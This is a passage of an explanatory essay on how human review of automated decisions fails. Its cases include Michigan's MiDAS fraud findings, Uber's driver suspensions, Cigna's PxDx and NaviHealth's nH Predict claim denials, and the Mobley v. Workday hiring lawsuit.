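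The agency said that in most reversals people had received money they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud, so these percentages don't mean that 85% or 93% of the accused had been entitled to all their benefits. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report on cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72% of reversals to wage averaging. Missing weekly wage figures had once counted against the claimant, but the agency now dropped wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied those figures, which employers often failed to do.

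The number of people MiDAS wrongly accused is uncertain. The Ford School gives the common estimate of about 40,000. In May 2017, however, the agency used that figure for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose findings it later confirmed. Its final count of people accused was 49,910, and it did not say how many of them it had cleared.

Even so, the agency was imposing a large penalty on very weak evidence. An innocent claimant who had to repay the benefits plus a fourfold penalty would lose five dollars for every dollar the state lost to a missed fraud. If money were all that counted, the cost formula would justify a finding only when the chance of fraud was above five in six. The final review upheld 15% of the findings the computer made alone.

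The penalties also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state's fund of penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

### Fixed rules can do this as well as learned models

MiDAS used "logic trees", sets of if-then rules that agency staff had written, rather than a machine-learning model. The district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The vendors stressed this in their defence, but it makes no difference to a claimant. Whether the flag comes from a trained model or a rule about wages, the software classifies someone as a likely fraudster, and a decision rule turns that classification into a penalty. If the agency had replaced its wage comparison with an excellent predictive model and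 kept everything else, flagged claimants who missed the questionnaire would still have owed the penalty.

Fixed rules have the advantage that people can read them before using them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner would then have looked at each case, although agreeing with the software would have been easier than disagreeing, which required a manager's approval.

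When the findings were criticized, an agency spokesman said in WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information. FAST, the company that built MiDAS, said it had followed the agency's instructions. The spokesman was right in a narrow sense, since the software did apply the agency's rules. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that they were too frequent. The following month, a federal official told her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings, and she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. According to the Associated Press (2017), Michigan then passed a law requiring a state worker to verify any finding of fraud.

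### Uber's driver deactivations

Uber's software suspended drivers when it detected signs of fraud. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples: drivers who seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and those who seemed to have accepted trips without intending to complete them. Both judgments are guesses about intent, as in Michigan. A location record shows that a driver took a longer route, but not whether a road was closed or the passenger asked for the detour. A person could have asked the driver, or held back the disputed part of the fare while checking. Instead the software blocked the account, so the driver could not earn money through Uber until it reopened.

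Some drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud sued the company in the Netherlands. Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had no example of the team contacting a suspended driver and using the conversation to decide whether to make the removal permanent. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer, explains that the court treated the decisions as solely automated and overturned the lower court on that point.

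A larger case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which oversees Uber because its European headquarters are in the Netherlands, announced a fine of €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. It ruled that Uber had broken the European Union's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and had not told drivers enough about how the system worked. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection regulator, CNIL, described a "complete absence of human intervention".

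Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted that the regulator had not published a total either. It also reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone. That is hard to reconcile with Uber's claim that it never did, though the wording may be the journalist's.

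The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and that no court had made a final decision. The dispute over permanent removals may therefore take years to settle. The temporary suspensions are less contested, since Uber's main defence is that they were short.

### When nobody answers

Both systems imposed a penalty unless someone intervened. Michigan's system treated a claimant's silence as a confession after 10 or 14 days, and the debt became final after another 30 days without a response. Uber's system didn't ask the driver any questions, and the account stayed blocked until someone reopened it.

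Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent ones. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 committed fraud, and 60% of both groups never see the questionnaire. If everyone else replies, the software will issue fraud findings against 60 guilty people and 540 innocent ones. Only 10% of its findings will be correct, the same as if it had picked people from its list at random. Even if some guilty people see the questionnaire and ignore it, so that 90% of the guilty stay silent, only 14% of the findings will be correct.

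The agency's spokesman said that it "can't wait forever" for replies, which is fair, and courts also rule against people who fail to respond to a lawsuit. But when an agency has to close a case without a reply, it could reclaim the overpayment without alleging fraud, or refer the case to an employee. Gerdes describes an earlier case in which the agency asked a bankruptcy court to accept its fraud finding against a man named Barrid Green. The judge refused because the agency had held no hearing, and tried the question himself. He did not believe Green's explanation and ruled that Green still owed $39,400 for benefits he had claimed while hiding a part-time job.

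### Acting before checking

Sometimes it makes sense to act before reviewing a case. A bank that blocks a stolen card can't wait for an investigation, and a ride-hailing company might have equally good reason to suspend a driver who seems dangerous. A suspected detour seems less urgent because the company can refund the passenger later. Uber's point that the suspensions were brief matters, since a driver who loses an hour's work suffers much less than one who loses a month's. But a suspension lasts until someone reviews it. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

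Michigan could not cite urgency as a reason to skip review. MiDAS was often examining benefits that the agency had paid years earlier, so a few more weeks of checking would have done the state little harm. The appeals court observed that months or years could pass between a finding and the first deduction. The agency had time to check its findings, but it checked them only if the claimant objected.

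### Leaving it to the accused to object

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the person affected knows about the decision, understands the reason for it and acts before the deadline. Teddy Broe, who sued alongside Bauserman, missed the deadline because the agency sent its notices to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered and found in his favour.

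Appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period (4,955, compared with 62,784 that went unchallenged). When the agency finally checked the unchallenged cases, it reversed 70% of them. Until then, a manager looking at the low appeal rate might have concluded that most people accepted the findings.

Uber's drivers had trouble finding out what they were accused of. In the Amsterdam case, the company argued that details of its fraud detection were trade secrets and could help people evade it. The court ruled that neither reason justified withholding the information from drivers who had lost their work, and ordered Uber to give them the data behind its decisions so that they could check it.

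## How does human review survive on paper but stop working?

After the MiDAS scandal, Michigan required a state worker to verify every finding of fraud. This protects claimants only if the worker has time to examine the case and is free to disagree with the software. American health insurers have long employed doctors to review the claims they reject, and reporters, Senate investigators and courts have learned much about what those reviews involve.

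### Too little time

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system checks the diagnosis on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna can pay automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

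In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one of them said. The reviews took 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

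In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't offer another. Cigna's scorecards for its medical directors provide a rough check. One director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which left her less than 10 seconds for each, even if she did nothing else for some 330 working hours. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecards count denials, and the company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

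Cigna says it designed PxDx to speed up payment, and that patients have already had the treatment by the time anyone reviews the bill. According to its lawyers, the medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Nobody needs five minutes to see that a code is missing from a list, and a clerk could see it as well as a doctor. If the doctor checks nothing else, then the people who wrote the list made the decision, and her signature only makes it look as if a doctor considered the patient.

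The system also made inexpensive claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change would save money only if doctors skipped the review.

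More time does not guarantee a good review. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient needs a test to get one on record. An independent doctor ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would reveal few of its mistakes.

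### Targets that match the prediction

A reviewer with enough time may still have a reason not to disagree. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages nursing-home care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare. Its software, nH Predict, predicts when a patient will be ready to leave by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a medical news site, investigated the software in a series available on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

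Software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a doctor working as a medical director at NaviHealth had cited the prediction in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. But a prediction of how long similar patients stay cannot show whether this patient has recovered. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

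The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) recounts later stories in the series, which reported that NaviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the software predicted, and later within 1%. For a stay like Walter's, 1% is about four hours. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's doctors deferred to the software. STAT's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* adds that employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs.

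STAT calls the 1% an overall target. If NaviHealth applied it to averages, a case manager could perhaps have kept one patient longer when another went home early. But if her patients were sicker than the software predicted, she could have met the target only by sending some of them home too soon.

NaviHealth told STAT that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps families and medical staff plan a patient's care. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both statements could be true even if staff had a target to meet, since an employee can make every decision herself and still lose her job if those decisions miss the target.

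Such a target also makes the software look better than it is. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home, her stay matches the prediction almost exactly, whether or not she was ready to leave. As with the radiotherapy model, acting on the prediction has helped make it come true. A manager who compared predicted and actual stays could conclude that the case managers were right to trust the software.

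### What the Senate found

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, gives UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for post-acute care, which includes care in nursing homes and other places where people recover after leaving the hospital.

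| Year | Share of requests UnitedHealthcare denied |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% |

UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of the process during these years. In April 2021 one of its committees approved a tool that had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests. A doctor or nurse still had to confirm that the main evidence was acceptable. In tests, another tool sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the committee's minutes, the extra denials came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review".

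That explanation could be correct. Software that finds a relevant page in a long medical file would help a careful reviewer, and some of what she found would justify a denial. Software that made it easier to deny a claim without reading the file would also produce faster reviews and more denials. To tell which happened, someone would have to review a sample of the denied cases again from the full records.

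The subcommittee did not establish that software caused the increase, but called the figures troubling either way. Its caution was justified, because people can learn to deny more care without help from a model. At Humana, another of the three insurers, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions that stressed to reviewers how expensive these hospitals were. The investigators could not determine how far Humana was using software to deny requests. The report still recommends new rules to keep software from unduly influencing reviewers, who may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations.

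### The lawsuits

Patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, and much of each case depends on a promise in the insurer's documents that medical staff would make the decisions.

Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would make the decision, because a medical director approved each denial. The judge rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges do on a motion to dismiss. He held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

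Cigna also won several points. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. He also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it never used the system on their claims. The remaining patients can therefore win by showing that no doctor really decided, without having to show that the decisions were wrong. It is still unknown how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

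In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed several state-law claims but let the patients sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth has since objected that some of the patients' requests for information about nH Predict rest on the "faulty premise" that it uses the tool to decide coverage. In its March *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later and ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether anyone designed it to replace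 doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, but it doesn't have to hand over the source code. This seems the right emphasis, since the code could show how the software predicts a discharge date but not whether an employee was free to ignore that date.

The same court reset the timetable in its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana, which also used NaviHealth, faces a class action on nearly identical facts (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Neither the California nor the Minnesota court has decided whether the insurer let software make its decisions.

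### The cost of disagreeing

An organisation can discourage overrides without setting a target for them, often just by making them take longer. For example, a consulting firm proposed a review process for MiDAS that required a manager's approval for overrides.

Suppose an officer at the benefit agency has to close 150 flagged claims in a seven-hour day. Confirming a flag takes her two minutes, but overriding one takes 20 because she has to write a justification and find a supervisor to sign it. Confirming every flag would take five hours. Each override adds 18 minutes, so in the remaining two hours she can override at most six flags, or 4% of the total. If 30 flags are wrong, at least 24 will stand however good her judgement is.

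Blame can have the same effect. If the officer clears a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, her name is on the override. If she stops an honest claim, she can point to the score, and the claimant bears most of the harm. Suppose that clearing a fraudulent claim would do her career ten times as much harm as stopping an honest one. By the cost formula, she protects herself by stopping any claim with more than a one in eleven (about 9%) chance of being fraudulent. In the earlier example, only 15% of the model's flags were correct, which is still above that threshold. She could therefore read every file carefully, know that most of the flagged claimants were honest, and still confirm every flag for which she had no further evidence.

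Training officers to be sceptical of software may therefore achieve little by itself, since the officer in this example doesn't trust the model too much. To change what she does, the agency would have to change what happens to her after a mistake, for instance by recording wrongly stopped payments against the officer who confirmed them.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, adds that software companies and government agencies benefit from this arrangement. He surveyed 41 laws and official guidelines that call for human oversight, and argues that they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms with a false sense of security and then blame junior staff for the harm. The agency can say that an officer approved the result.

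### Why people stop looking

Even reviewers with enough time and nothing to fear may follow an automated output without checking it against other available information, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer who first sees the label "high risk" may not open the claimant's file, or may open it and read an ordinary gap in work history as suspicious.

Alert fatigue has the opposite result. People who receive too many false alarms start dismissing them unread, and an officer who finds that 85% of her flags are wrong may begin to clear them all. Whether reviewers start accepting or dismissing flags without looking at the evidence probably depends on which action is easier and how often the software seems to be right.

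An accurate model makes checking feel pointless, because the officer doing it almost never finds an error. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and each file takes five minutes to check, she will work for more than eight hours for every error she could find. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she will work for over two weeks. She may also overlook the error, and unless the claimant appeals, nobody will tell her. Checking may still be worthwhile, because some wrong decisions do enough harm to justify spending a day to catch one.

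In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of three specialists in computer science or psychology checked marks that an AI model had given to students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or those the model was likely to have marked too high. Some looked at answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is unlikely to uncover the worst mistakes.

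The workshops were small and the researchers chose the time limit, so the results can't show how often professional reviewers behave this way. They do suggest that employers should tell reviewers what to look for. The researchers also draw on earlier work that says an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. STAT reported that NaviHealth's case managers could see that a patient was not ready to go home but lacked the power to keep the patient in care. Cigna's medical directors had the power to reject a denial, but ProPublica reported that they did not see the patient's records.

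### When cases arrive faster than people can check them

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) offers an explanation of how review breaks down when people approve code written by AI agents. Most of the argument applies to any queue of decisions where mistakes have serious consequences.

A reviewer can understand each decision before she approves it as long as the number awaiting approval each day is no more than she can properly verify. Above that number, she has less time for each decision, and past some multiple of it, she no longer has time to work out what she is approving. The procedure still requires her signature, so she keeps signing, but she relies on substitutes such as a message that the automated checks have passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". The result is what they call a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority to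 approve a decision and the capacity to understand it.

A medical director at Cigna rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes a claim, she could have checked about 4,000 in that time, so she was handling about 30 times as many as she could have verified. Her signatures would have looked the same at either volume, because a log normally records that someone approved a decision but not what they read first. An auditor who checked only that every denial had a doctor's signature would have found nothing wrong.

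Romanchuk and Bondar make two further claims that still need evidence, since their paper is conceptual and contains no data. They claim first that verification collapses suddenly once the workload passes the critical point. It might instead decline gradually, with an overworked officer still checking one file in five. They also claim that additional automated checks make review worse, because reviewers look at the results of the checks instead of the work itself. That is plausible where reviewers are already overloaded, but a check that reliably catches simple mistakes could also leave them more time for difficult cases.

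They also argue that better tools and training can only postpone the problem, since software can always produce more decisions than a fixed number of people can verify. This argument is more convincing for AI agents than for insurance, where patients submit a limited number of claims. Cigna could have employed more doctors, or paid the claims its doctors had no time to review. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors. So Cigna's doctors were short of time because of how much the company chose to spend on review, even if hiring enough of them would have raised the cost of insurance.

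Romanchuk and Bondar suggest, as one solution, making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system, instead of holding a reviewer responsible for each decision. At Cigna this could mean naming the person who answers for the PxDx list and for the share of its denials that turn out to be wrong. Patients would no longer have a doctor's signature on their letters, but they would know whom to hold responsible.

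### What a low override rate proves

Organisations often answer worries about automation by pointing out that staff can override the software. If staff rarely do so, critics take this as proof of rubber-stamping and the organisation takes it as proof that the software works, but the override rate alone can't settle the argument.

Suppose two agencies each receive 10,000 recommendations from a model, and the officers at each override 100 of them, always correctly.

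| | Wrong recommendations | Share that officers catch | Override rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful officers | 125 | 80% | 1% | 25 |
| Poor model, deferential officers | 2,000 | 5% | 1% | 1,900 |

An agency can find out which row it is in by reviewing a random sample of its confirmed cases again. The second reviewers should be experienced officers who have plenty of time and can't see the score or the first officer's decision. In a sample of 300, they should find about 58 errors at the second agency and probably one or none at the first. If they find none, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its confirmed decisions are wrong, provided the second review is reliable. Michigan did something similar, years too late, when it re-examined the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator.

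A second method is to plant recommendations the agency knows are wrong, count how many the officers catch, and make sure nobody acts on any of them. Officers at the first agency would catch about four in five, and those at the second about one in 20. The agency could also give half as many cases to some officers, chosen at random. If those officers override the model more often, and a second review shows they were right to, the others probably have too little time.

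Records of how long officers spend on a case and which documents they open are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A few seconds may be enough to spot a duplicate claim, but an officer who never opens the file can't have found anything in it. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to publish that evidence for public review. That would be much better than counting overrides.

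A high override rate is also inconclusive. The officers may be catching the model's mistakes, dismissing its flags out of fatigue, or replacing good recommendations with worse ones. Researchers have tested the last possibility in experiments.

Appeals also give a distorted picture of how often denials are wrong. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. As Potter explains, this is the share of appealed denials that were ultimately reversed, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would check the other 99,800. The patients who appealed may well have had the strongest cases. A reversal also doesn't always prove that the original denial was wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests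 for Post-Acute Care* points out that an insurer may give in to keep an appeal from reaching an independent reviewer, because losing there would lower the plan's official quality rating.

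## How can a score settle the outcome before a reviewer sees the case?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time, full authority and good judgement can correct only the cases that reach her. In hiring, benefits and policing, a score often takes effect before a case reaches her, and may determine which cases she sees or shape the evidence in them.

### Choosing from a shortlist

An employer receives 2,000 applications for one job. Software ranks them by how well they match the advertisement, and a recruiter reads the top 50, interviews whomever she chooses and hires one. She rejects 49 applicants herself, but the ranking has already excluded the other 1,950, or 97.5% of everyone rejected, without her reading their applications.

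When reviewers read only the 50 highest-scoring applications, whoever set that cut-off has decided how many go unread, and the ranking determines which ones. The applicant in 51st place may have scored a fraction of a point less than the one in 50th, but their application goes unread, just like the lowest-scoring one.

This can happen even if the software removes nobody. The recruiter may be able to scroll through all 2,000 applications, but reading them at three minutes each would take her 100 hours. She will probably stop once she has enough good candidates, and that point becomes the cut-off.

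This can suit the employer well. Suppose 20 of the applicants are outstanding and the software puts eight of them in the top 50. If the recruiter had read 50 applications at random, she would have had only about a 40% chance of finding even one. She has good reason to be pleased with the ranking, but she will never see the other 12 applications, so she can't tell whether those applicants were unlucky or shared something that lowered their scores.

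A strict cut-off also magnifies any skew in the ranking. Say 1,200 of the applicants are under forty and 800 are older, and the two groups are equally good. The software marks the older group down slightly, so that the typical older applicant outscores 38% of the younger ones instead of 50%. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the results are:

| Length of shortlist | Under forty | Forty and over | Older applicant's chance compared with a younger one's |
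|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 657 of 1,200 | 343 of 800 | About four-fifths |
| 50 | 38 of 1,200 | 12 of 800 | About half |

Without the skew, 20 of the 50 would have been forty or over. A recruiter who then ignores age has a 24% chance of hiring an older applicant instead of 40%. Anyone who audited her choices would find them fair. She might even hire the person ranked 43rd, which would look like proof that she doesn't just follow the ranking.

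The employer could estimate how many promising applicants it is missing by adding 50 randomly chosen applications from below the cutoff to the reviewer's pile, without telling her which they are. If she wanted to interview five of them, she would probably have wanted to interview about 195 of the 1,950 people she never considered.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing who is legally responsible for this kind of sorting. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

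Workday replied that it only supplies software. American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software company can be such an agent. If employers hand the job of rejecting candidates to another company, that company must obey the same law, whether it uses people or a program. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

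Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer used one to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule. She also asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

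She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday meant to discriminate, because he had offered no facts suggesting it. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

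Mobley's hundred rejections were enough for the case to proceed, but on their own they are weak evidence. If every application had the 2.5% chance of reaching a shortlist in the example above, one applicant in 12 would fail 100 times in a row by luck. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. strongly suggests that no recruiter was involved, but it could have come from a simple rule the employer wrote, as in the spreadsheet case, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence. An applicant can't tell from the email whether a rule or a score led to the rejection.

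#### Is a label a recommendation?

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over and invite them to join the age claim, an arrangement called a collective action. Workday argued that nobody could belong to it because the company does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

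Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rejected that argument. She wrote that software can take part in a decision even if it can't reject anyone by itself, and that a "low" label could count as a refusal to recommend. She left open whether "fair" or "good" would count too. This seems to me an accurate description of how people use such labels, though how much a label matters depends on how many applications there are. A recruiter with six may still read one labeled "low", while one with 2,000 probably won't.

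The order also dealt with the difficulty of challenging a ranking, since the applicant in 1,400th place can hardly prove that he would have got the job. Lin held that applicants who expect to use Workday again can ask the court to stop the practice without proving that they would have been hired, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want money may have to show more.

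The test at this stage was lenient, and Lin did not find that the software discriminates. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join the case. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

#### The rulings of 2026

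HR Dive reported that in March 2026 Lin confirmed that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, which Workday had disputed. In July, she refused to let the company appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In between, on 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Workday had objected that the law does not cover people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs alleged a sufficient link to California by saying that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Under this law, the company is liable for its own part in screening, whether or not the employer is liable. Lin also kept a claim that the software can detect signs of illness, such as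 medical leave, and mark applicants down for them. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

Workday calls the allegations false. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs can't check those tests because Lin ruled earlier in June that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, as Law360 reported. Looking only at qualifications would not rule out bias, since an illness can leave a gap in someone's work history that looks like a weakness in their qualifications.

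On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that it made none of the disputed decisions, because each employer's own recruiters choose whom to reject. It argues that the case concerns three separate features, built by two companies on different data, which each customer can switch on and configure. It also says that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

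These arguments are stronger against trying all the claims together than against the idea that a score can settle an outcome. If thousands of employers use different features in different ways, a court may have no single practice to judge. That variation also matters to applicants. Someone with an independent 10% chance of being shortlisted by each of 20 employers has an 88% chance of being shortlisted by at least one. If all 20 relied on the same score with the same cut-off, the chance would stay at 10%. Jobs and settings differ, so Workday's applicants are somewhere between these extremes, and nobody outside the case can say where.

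Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This undermines the applicants' statements as proof of discrimination, but it is poor evidence that the features are harmless. In the shortlist example, the skew halves an older applicant's chance of reaching the top 50. But about 97% of younger applicants and 98.5% of older ones miss it, so almost everyone would report rejection or silence with or without the skew.

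Data on how often recruiters open applications with each label, and how often they interview those applicants, would be more useful. Workday is right that recruiters decide if they interview "low" applicants about as often as equally qualified "strong" ones, but if they hardly ever open a "low" application, the label determines the outcome. A court would then need to compare the labels by age. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert did not analyse age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years might serve instead. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

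Applicants can bring such a case only if they know a score exists. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a suit filed in January 2026 against another hiring software company. The plaintiff alleges that Eightfold gathers data from social media and other sources and scores applicants' likely success without telling them. The plaintiff argues that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, so applicants should be able to see and correct the information it holds on them. Applicants could win on that theory without proving discrimination.

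### Who gets a person's attention

A shortlist limits which applicants a person considers. Many organisations similarly use scores to choose which cases go to a person and which ones software will finish. At the Department for Work and Pensions, for example, a request for an advance goes through automatically unless a fraud control flags it.

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, study this as multi-stage profiling, a process that mixes manual and automated steps and can affect different people in different ways. They identify five complications it creates for Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection rule on solely automated decisions, which Uber broke. One is that an organisation can automate decisions about some people even though human involvement is adequate in general.

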